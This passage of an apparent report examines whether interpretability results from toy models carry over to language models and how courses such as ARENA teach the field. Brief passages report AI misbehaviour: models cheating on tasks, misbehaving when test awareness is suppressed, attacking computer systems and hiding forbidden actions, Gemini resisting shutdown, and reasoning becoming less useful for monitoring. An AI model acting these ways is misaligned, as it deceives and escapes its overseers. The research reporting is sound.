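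| Configurational | Their geometry | Both occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott thinks only the functional match is necessary, but the others can strengthen the case. They can also reveal differences that a functional test misses. For example, Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a second kind of induction head, which does the same job as the toy model's but works differently with the earlier head.

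Trott tested two of the five on a very simple mechanism, attention to the previous token. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention a head pays from token *i* to token *j* in a sentence of *n* tokens, the head's score is

1/(*n* − 1) × sum of *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) for *i* = 2 to *n*

A score of 1 means that the head always attends one position back. Trott calculated this score for Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences from ten English stories. Each size came in nine versions with different random seeds, which set the starting weights among other things, and Trott examined 16 stages of training.

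Strong previous-token attention appeared at a very consistent time, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. The layer containing the strongest heads varied more than the timing. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, and there was little agreement across model sizes.

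These results are encouraging but modest. Curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly even if their timing differs somewhat, and Trott had few stages to compare after step 1,000. The models all had the same basic design and training text. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether the models' predictions depended on them. Trott describes the study as something like a minimum test of whether findings generalise at all.

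Trott also suggests looking for mechanisms that carry over among those that work directly on tokens, help with next-token prediction and can extend to more abstract patterns. Induction heads meet all three criteria. Modular addition seems a poor candidate by these criteria, yet researchers found its periodic representation of numbers in language models. The criteria may therefore work better for mechanisms than for representations.

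One objection is that automated tools could make this kind of inference unnecessary by letting researchers analyse each new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the results. The objection is stronger now that AI agents can describe large numbers of neurons, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. But automation doesn't supply the correct answers that make toy models useful for testing methods, and outside researchers can't run these tools on a model whose weights are secret.

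### Causal claims that fail to generalise

Some findings fail to carry over to other models because the claim was too strong even for the model originally studied. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim. Its main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

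At the lowest level, researchers observe that some internal activity *h* predicts refusal:

P(refusal | *h*) ≠ P(refusal)

Probes provide evidence of this kind. At the next level, they set the activity to a chosen value *v* and measure

P(refusal | do(*h* = *v*))

where "do" marks a value that someone has imposed instead of merely observed. A change in refusals shows that the intervention works on the prompts tested. It doesn't establish that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks. The highest level concerns a single case: if a jailbreak succeeded, what change in activity would have made the model refuse that same prompt?

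Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next level up, and that interpretability researchers often make such claims anyway. For example, a description that predicts when an SAE feature is active is evidence at the lowest level, but researchers may treat it as the feature's meaning.

The warning about single cases seems too pessimistic in one respect. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with different internal activity, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is still hard to know what the change represented, because an edit meant to affect only refusal may also affect the model's tone or its grasp of the topic.

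Even a correct causal claim can give different results elsewhere. Suppose removing a copying head lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on questions whose answer is in the prompt and has no effect on other questions. The average effect in a new setting is

sum over *z* of P_new(*z*) × effect(*z*)

where *z* is the type of question. If 80% of the questions allow copying, the average loss is 40 points. If 10% do, it is 5 points, although the mechanism is exactly the same. This may be part of the reason why induction heads mattered so much for the "Foo" and "Bar" labels and so little across Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks. To carry over a number as well as a mechanism, researchers have to know how the mix of cases changes. They also need evidence that the effect on each type of case stays the same, which is hard to get for a much larger model.

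### From hope to a warning

In 2022 and 2023, many researchers saw small networks as a route to understanding large ones. Neel Nanda was one of the most influential. In *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*, part of a series on concrete open problems (COP) in mechanistic interpretability (MI), Nanda acknowledged that work on general puzzles of deep learning was less direct than work on real language models, but expected that "being less confused about deep learning will help a lot".

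Nanda later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the modular addition result had been a particular inspiration. If a small network contained such an unexpectedly elegant algorithm, perhaps researchers could understand everything important in larger models too. Nanda thought the attempt would probably fail but was worth making because success would matter so much.

Nanda also warned against relying on toy models alone. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview from the earlier, more hopeful period, Nanda called it "a really crucial mistake" to write detailed research proposals about toy models without ever planning to check whether the same thing happens in real language models. The warning didn't imply that the larger project was hopeless, since Nanda also said in the interview that it was embarrassing how little the field had tried.

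By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda no longer expected researchers to come close to completely understanding real models, which had turned out to be too messy. To guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to understand so much of it that no deception could be hidden in the rest, and Nanda saw no realistic way to do that. Partial understanding had still produced useful results, such as probes that detect harmful requests using little compute. Nanda therefore still supported interpretability research, but with less ambitious goals.

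### Google DeepMind turns to current models

On 1 December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Several of its signatories had worked on well-known toy models. They included Bilal Chughtai, who had studied group operations with Nanda, and János Kramár, who had helped build Tracr.

The team gave two reasons. Models had become more interesting because they now showed behaviour that earlier models hadn't, such as cheating on tasks or recognising tests. Attempts to explain networks completely had also made disappointing progress. This second reason came largely from the team's experience with SAEs. It had worked on them for much of 2024 and measured progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a network's activity, but nobody knew what error would be low enough. Practical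 tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts, had been far more informative.

The team now wanted every project to have a *proxy task*, an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. One example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but which had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Their best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

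*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers who want to explore freely to start in a "robustly useful" setting, such as a current reasoning model. It doesn't count toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, or model organisms as robustly useful, because researchers could too easily end up studying oddities that don't generalise. The team accepts that good projects can use these systems, but holds such projects to a higher standard.

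Yet the team also recommends auditing games, which use model organisms. The distinction is reasonable because a blind test has a known answer, while in open-ended work researchers may mistake a quirk of an artificial model for a discovery. But the difference is smaller than it looks, since the way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easily tools find it.

Studying current models doesn't guarantee that results will carry over either. The team cares most about future systems, which nobody can study yet, so today's frontier model is also a stand-in. It is probably a better one than a two-layer transformer, but researchers still need to explain why a result on it should hold for future systems. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point when they propose causal analysis for judging when success on a proxy should generalise.

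The disagreement also depends on how soon the work has to produce useful results. The team wants them within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, will arrive in two to five. Someone who expects to have several decades for the work has more reason to pursue basic science, although the team thinks regular practical tests would speed that up too.

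### The ambitious reply

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, defended the goal of complete understanding. The Google DeepMind team hadn't ruled out reaching that goal, but wanted researchers to judge such work by its results on practical tasks. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which intermediate results count as progress. Tests of practical benefit will undervalue the early steps if a complete explanation becomes useful only when it is nearly finished, but without those tests researchers could spend years on an explanation that never gets close to completion.

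In January 2026, ARC criticised the ambitious side for a different reason. Hilton faulted this side in particular for neglecting slightly complicated networks, and offered AlgZoo as a challenge to any ambitious programme. ARC acknowledged earlier attempts at full understanding, including those on modular addition and groups, but didn't think the field was close to explaining the AlgZoo networks. On this view, researchers moved on from toy models too early, before they could explain anything much harder than modular addition.

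Researchers can pursue ambitious goals without relying on small models, though. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the outlook for understanding networks was much better than many had feared, because researchers can study the neurons of large models directly.

### A place to learn what understanding is

The best scientific defence of toy models is that researchers can make exact calculations in them, which doesn't require large models to contain the same mechanisms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) recommends "pared-down yet representative" settings for this reason. Its examples include deep linear networks, which are ordinary networks without the nonlinear steps.

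The simplest one multiplies its input by a weight *w*₁ and then by another weight *w*₂, so its overall strength is *a* = *w*₁*w*₂. Suppose the correct strength is *s*, the two weights start out equal, and training reduces the error (*s* − *a*)²/2 in very small steps. Then

rate of change of *a* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

When *a* is close to zero, it hardly grows. It then rises quickly and levels off at *s*. Starting from 0.001, it reaches half its final value at time 1.9 if *s* is 2, at 3.5 if *s* is 1, and at 6.2 if *s* is 0.5. Under suitable conditions, a larger linear network behaves like many separate copies of this equation, so it learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and learns each one fairly suddenly.

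Such a network can't do induction or use a ReLU to filter out interference, so it can't show how those mechanisms work. But it explains precisely how gradual training can produce sudden progress, and researchers can test whether real models follow the same pattern. The toy model of superposition was most convincing when it made a similarly testable prediction, about how loss falls as a model gets wider. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* also mentions a more modest use for simple cases, which is that any complete theory would have to cover them.

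*The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM* makes a broader case for small models. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected this essay under its rule against text written with language models. The essay compares small networks to Mendel's peas and to the mice in which the cancer researcher Judah Folkman tested new drugs. Folkman claimed only that he could cure mice. The essay argues that researchers should likewise use small networks to learn "how understanding works at all" and then find out which principles hold at larger scale.

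AlgZoo gives this argument some support. If researchers can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, size can't be the only obstacle, and a small network is an easy place to look for the others. But the comparison with mice also suggests that researchers need to test what works in small models on frontier models, just as drugs that work in mice are tested in people before doctors prescribe them.

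The field of AI had a similar dispute over "micro-worlds", simple artificial domains for which MIT researchers built programs around 1970. The researchers hoped to extend these domains towards everyday life. The best-known program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, followed English instructions to move simulated blocks. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that micro-worlds weren't small pieces of the real world. He argued that everyday situations make sense against a vast background of shared practices, which micro-worlds left out, so combining them would not produce ordinary understanding. Toy models carry a related risk, because simplifying may remove whatever makes large models hard to explain. But the micro-world researchers were trying to build a general system that didn't yet exist, whereas interpretability researchers are trying to explain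 large models that already do. Interpretability researchers can therefore test a lesson from a toy directly on those models, and the toy can be useful even if nobody could ever extend it into a language model.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had published the original work on induction heads and the toy model of superposition, described a shift in its priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason was that a full explanation had proved difficult, but much of it was new demand from investigators, who needed to know what had led Claude and other models to attack real computer systems and try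 to cover up forbidden actions.

Lindsey also expects that monitoring models by reading what they write will become harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This complicates the Google DeepMind team's advice to try simple methods first. That team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes resisted being shut down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will more often have to look inside them to explain such behavior.

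Anthropic's change reflects urgency as well as disappointment, so it is weak evidence about whether findings from toy models carry over. A team that needs results within 18 months may have good reason to work directly on its current models, even if it would eventually learn more from a toy model. Anthropic also still plans to do basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

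## How new researchers are taught, and how the teaching could correct for this

Courses for new interpretability researchers, like the laboratories, have moved towards pretrained language models. Toy models now account for a third of the interpretability exercise sets in one widely used course. Neel Nanda, who pointed many newcomers to small networks in 2022, now advises against research on them. Toy models are still a good way to learn the basic techniques, but the course outlines separate toy exercises from language-model exercises. Students could easily finish both without testing a lesson from a toy model on a language model.

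### ARENA, set by set

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) runs a course of four to five weeks in London and publishes its exercises free online. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, lists the twelve sets in its interpretability chapter as of August 2026:

| Set | What students study | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers from Scratch | A transformer they build themselves | Groundwork |
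| Intro to Mech Interp | Induction heads and the circuits inside attention heads | Groundwork |
| Linear Probes | True and false statements, and deception | Pretrained |
| Function Vectors & Model Steering | Vectors that make a model do a task | Pretrained |
| Interpretability with SAEs | Features in models such as GPT-2 and Gemma | Pretrained |
| Activation Oracles | Models that answer questions about another model's activity | Pretrained |
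| Indirect Object Identification | How GPT-2 Small works out which of two people received something | Pretrained |
| SAE Circuits | Connections between features | Pretrained |
| Balanced Bracket Classifier | Whether brackets match | Toy |
| Grokking & Modular Arithmetic | Addition on a clock face | Toy |
| OthelloGPT | Legal moves in a board game | Toy |
| Superposition & SAEs | Made-up features in a few dimensions | Toy |

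That makes four sets on toy models, six on pretrained models and two on groundwork. The count is rough because a set can mix both kinds of model, and the groundwork includes ideas that came from two-layer toy models. ARENA also offers monthly puzzles on algorithmic tasks, and a separate chapter on alignment science has five sets about the behaviour of language models. According to Kaieda, the course's code repository describes everything after the two groundwork sets as optional, though that description may be out of date.

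The toys' share has fallen because ARENA added other material. In *New ARENA material* (2026), ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, announced new sets on probes and activation oracles and split a long set on SAEs in two. If nothing else changed, the chapter previously had nine sets, including the same four toys.

Toy models make up less of the taught course than of the online material. For the interpretability week in January 2026, ARENA lists superposition among the topics but not grokking, Othello or brackets. The list for the next course, in May and June, is similar but also includes activation oracles and attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another.

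In 2023, an earlier version of the course spent eight days on transformers and interpretability. O'Rourke and McDougall report that much of this material came from Nanda's work. They thought interpretability took up too much of the course, and suggested that it was popular with new researchers partly because there was so much teaching material for it. If so, the choice of exercises affects what the field studies later.

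*How ARENA course material gets made* says that interpretability topics should be active areas of research, and gives this as one reason for leaving out a technique called causal tracing. Modular addition probably wouldn't meet that standard now, so the better reason to keep it is that it teaches basic skills.

### From open problems to a warning about fads

In December 2022, Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mainly for people new to the field. The spreadsheet version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 entries. Ninety are under headings explicitly about toy models: 23 on toy language models, 33 on algorithmic problems, 20 on toy models of superposition and 14 on how networks learn algorithmic tasks. Another 101 concern circuits or learned features in language models, although some of those models have only one or two layers.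 The rest cover topics such as tools, image models and reinforcement learning.

All seven entries under the heading "Beginner problems" are toy problems, such as sorting a list or taking the larger of two numbers. But the spreadsheet gives 25 entries on learned features the same grade, A (the easiest), so beginners could have started with those instead.

The list also contains much of what a better exercise would need. It includes problems on comparing a toy version of indirect object identification with the circuit in GPT-2 Small, and on finding cases where standard techniques fail. Three problems on addition even form a sequence: modular addition (graded A), five-digit addition in a small network (B), and two-digit addition in a language model (C). However, they are in different parts of the list, with no suggestion that a student who has solved the first should try the third.

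In a talk about the list, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda aimed to excite people about the field. *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, written earlier for newcomers, was largely an annotated guide to McDougall's tutorials. Students who followed either Nanda or ARENA would therefore have seen much of the same material.

Nanda's newer guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), instead recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each, and only then moving to longer research. All seven of its suggested starter projects use language models, and two of the projects use models that researchers trained to have a secret or a harmful tendency.

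The guide lists toy models of algorithmic tasks among the field's past fads, including Nanda's own work on grokking. Nanda argues that researchers already know such models are sometimes interpretable, and that more specific insights are unlikely to carry over because the models are too artificial. The guide also describes minor improvements to SAEs as a fad that is ending, so its objection isn't only to small models.

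Mentoring programmes judge applicants more by their research than by the courses they have taken. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Nanda, one of the mentors, says that many applicants new to the field spend a weekend on a small project for their application. Given the guide's advice, they would probably do better to study a language model than another network that does modular addition.

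University teaching varies. A course at Northeastern University begins with the logit lens, a technique that translates a language model's intermediate activity into words. The first week's required reading includes a study that found multilingual models often pass through English on the way to an answer. Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper on very small transformers is supplementary reading. Bau Lab, which hosts the course, also publishes toy problems. In its *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for instance, students work out how a small network counts the different symbols in a list.

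Other teachers still start with the smallest case. The lecture *Interpretability* begins with a transformer that has no layers and adds one mechanism at a time. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) instead expects students to be able to explain a finding about a frontier model, and to argue both for and against relying on interpretability to detect deception.

### What toys teach well

Google Research's interactive article on grokking is a good example of teaching with small models. In one task, a network receives 30 digits, each 0 or 1, and must predict whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are irrelevant, but the network can use them to memorise its training examples. Readers can watch the weights on these digits shrink as the network begins to generalise. They can tell which weights are useful because they know the rule.

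Students can also run such experiments quickly and cheaply. Kaieda found an ordinary processor fast enough for the superposition set, but warns that people whose computers have little memory may have to rent a GPU or skip the parts of the SAE set that use Gemma. Nanda's guide recommends first learning the skills that give feedback within minutes or hours, such as running an experiment and interpreting its result.

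A small network also makes gaps in understanding hard to hide. In a set of exercises from Transformer Circuits, students write the individual weights of attention heads by hand. If a student has misunderstood how a head works, the algorithm they are trying to build will fail. The exercises' creators used them to check their own understanding of transformers down to single parameters.

### Habits that may not carry over

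The same features may teach bad habits. Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers' own mistakes suggest three habits to look out for.

Students may come to expect a network to use one clean algorithm for each task. Teachers can set a toy model as an exercise only if someone has already explained it, so students mostly see the networks that turned out to be understandable. Even for modular addition, a course that covers only the "clock" algorithm leaves out the networks that learned the "pizza" algorithm and those that fitted neither description. Language models may combine several methods to work out a single sum.

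They may also trust a method because it worked once. The modular addition exercise uses a Fourier transform because it works well on that task. Students who move on to pretrained models soon meet harder cases. Kaieda is preparing articles about two of them. In one, GPT-2 kept working after losing an attention head. In the other, two tools gave opposite results on whether a head was important. ARENA has begun to teach students about this problem. In one of its newer exercises, a steering experiment fails and students have to work out why.

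The third habit is choosing features in advance. Students who probe Othello-GPT already know that the board has 64 squares and what can be on each one. A lecture at Heidelberg University covers the change of labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", but both sets come from the rules of the game. Researchers have no such rules for choosing a language model's features, and a probe for a plausible feature may succeed just by picking up the wording of the text.

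### Little evidence on what students learn

ARENA measures learning mainly by asking participants to rate themselves. Average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10 in the course that ended in June 2026, and from 4.2 to 8.7 in the January course. ARENA acknowledges that self-assessment is imperfect. It is especially poor at detecting the habits above, because a student who trusts a weak explanation will also feel confident.

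In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures that didn't depend on self-reports, so they proposed judging final projects on criteria including depth of understanding, originality and whether others could repeat the work. Such scores would help, but there would still be no comparison between students who had studied toy models and similar students who hadn't.

Evidence from careers has a similar weakness. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies, but engaged or successful alumni were more likely to answer. Respondents could say what they thought MATS had done for them, but not what would have happened without it. None of these sources shows whether toy exercises make people better or worse at studying language models.

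### A proposal: follow each toy with a test

The correction below is this report's own proposal, and no course has tried it. After each toy exercise, students would write down what the toy model leads them to expect of an open-weight language model (one whose parameters anyone can download). They would then test the prediction, compare the result with a simple baseline and look for a rival explanation. They would wait until after these steps to read about a published case in which the toy model's lesson failed.

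The order matters. Students who read about the failure first would know what to predict, and would learn little about their own judgement. The table gives possible versions for four exercises:

| Toy exercise | Prediction to test | Simple baseline | Case to read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Removing the strongest ones ruins few-shot learning | Remove random heads from the same layers | Yin and Steinhardt's comparison with function-vector heads |
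| Brackets | An explanation that works on Java also works on JavaScript | Predict from the last few characters | Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks |
| Othello-GPT | A linear probe can read a user's age from the model's activity | Predict age from the words alone | Garg's re-test of published probes |
| Superposition | An SAE feature for a general concept is active on every example | Train a linear probe on the same examples | The "starts with S" feature that missed "short" |

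Students should compare their methods against very simple baselines, even ones they are tempted to skip. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that actually works. Students should report when a boring method does as well as an elaborate one.

### One unit in full: modular addition and number features

The full unit takes 20 hours. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that represents numbers of up to three digits as single tokens and is good at two-digit addition. The model's weights alone need 16 gigabytes of memory (8 billion parameters at two bytes each), so many students would have to rent a GPU.

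| Step | Hours | Work | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 6 | Find the key frequencies in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113 | Over all 12,769 questions, accuracy is at least 95% with only these frequencies in the output and at most 5% without them |
| Prediction | 1 | Write down which waves the language model uses and how often editing them will change its answer as intended | The prediction includes a number and could turn out wrong |
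| Test | 5 | Edit the waves on 500 new sums | The student chose the layer and all settings on other sums |
| Baselines | 2 | Repeat the test with three other edits | The student reports every result, including any that favour a baseline |
| Rival explanation | 4 | Run a test on which two mechanisms disagree | The student wrote down both predictions first |
| Published failure | 2 | Compare the result with a published case | The student names the claim that failed and the evidence against it |

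A positive result isn't required. A student whose prediction fails can pass, while one who adjusts the prediction afterwards can't.

For the test, students give the model sums such as "36+59=" and record its residual stream at the first number. A transformer of this kind can't use later tokens here, so the vector *h*(*a*) for a number *a* doesn't depend on what follows. One short run for each number from 0 to 99 is enough. Students then use 80 of these vectors to fit

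*h*(*a*) ≈ *c* + *a* *s* + sum over *T* of [*u*_T cos(2π*a*/*T*) + *v*_T sin(2π*a*/*T*)]

where *c*, *s*, *u*_T and *v*_T are vectors. The term *a* *s* represents size, and the others represent waves of period *T*. Suppose a student predicted periods of 2, 5 and 10.

To test whether the model uses these waves, the student changes them from their values for 36 to their values for 38, but leaves the size term alone:

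*h′* = *h*(36) + sum over *T* of [*u*_T (cos(2π38/*T*) − cos(2π36/*T*)) + *v*_T (sin(2π38/*T*) − sin(2π36/*T*))]

The wave of period 2 stays the same, because both numbers are even. On the wave of period 10, the number moves from 0.6 to 0.8 of a turn. If the waves determine the last digit, the answer to 36 + 59 should change from 95 to 97. The student repeats this on 500 sums whose first number is one of the 20 numbers left out of the fit and counts how often the answer rises by exactly two.

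That count means little without the three other edits. The first adds a random vector of the same length, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The second fits a smooth curve (a degree-six polynomial) with as many free vectors as the waves use, then makes the change from 36 to 38 that the curve predicts, to test whether a small increase in size is enough. The third replaces the whole vector with the real one for 38, which shows how much any edit at that point could achieve.

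If *R* is the success rate with the waves, *C* the rate with random vectors and *F* the rate with the full replacement, the student calculates

(*R* − *C*)/(*F* − *C*)

If the rates are 46%, 1% and 91%, the waves achieve (46 − 1)/(91 − 1), or half, of what was possible. With 500 sums, the standard error of each rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, so if *F* and *C* differ by less than about 20 points, the student should use the practice sums to choose another layer. The student could reasonably say that the representation carried over if the ratio is at least one half and the waves clearly beat the polynomial. The threshold is arbitrary, so the student has to set it beforehand.

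Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model adds angles as the toy does. A memorised table of last digits would also change 95 to 97, because 8 and 9 add up to 17. To tell these explanations apart, students can find the MLP neurons that respond most selectively when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, then switch them off. If the model uses a table with a separate entry for each pair of digits, sums with these endings should suffer most. If it adds angles, sums of numbers ending in 7 and 8 should suffer similarly, because their answers also end in 5.

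This test isn't conclusive either, because disabling neurons that respond to "the answer ends in 5" would damage performance on both groups whether the model used rotation or a table. Students pass if they recognise this and fail if they report equal damage as proof of the clock. They then read how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and compare that method with what they found.

### Would the extra hours be worth it?

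A twenty-hour unit would take up about half of ARENA's interpretability week, and some participants already wanted more time to consolidate what they had learned. A course would have to drop other topics to teach every toy model this way. It could instead teach one full unit and add an hour to each of the other toy models, in which students write down a prediction and study a published failure. Coding assistants can write much of the code, so students could spend most of their time deciding what to test and checking the results.

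A course should also test whether the unit works. Teachers could give students an unfamiliar network and two explanations of it, one subtly wrong, and count how many students reject the wrong one. If 26 students were split evenly at random between the old course and the new, the standard error of the difference could be about 20 percentage points, so only a very large improvement would be distinguishable from chance. With 100 students in each group, it would be about 7 points. ARENA would have to combine several cohorts to learn much.

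Jacob Hilton's complaint that researchers neglect slightly complicated networks suggests that students should stay with small networks for longer and explain them more completely. Most toy exercises stop when students have found a plausible algorithm, but a full explanation of the ten-parameter network in AlgZoo also has to predict how often the network is wrong. Students who had met that standard would probably be less willing to accept a vague explanation of a language model.

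This advice also addresses a problem that testing on language models doesn't. When researchers disagreed about how small networks combine reorderings of five objects, they needed a better explanation of those same networks, and testing on a language model couldn't have settled the disagreement. For someone who wants to work on the theory of explanation, a few more weeks on small networks may well be better preparation than the unit above.

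Most newcomers will work on language models, though, and should probably start testing their expectations there early. They can still test the toy explanation further with little extra work. Before the six hours on modular addition end, students could predict which addition problems leave the smallest gap between the model's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. The clock and pizza algorithms imply different predictions, so a student who has found only the key frequencies can't tell which to expect.
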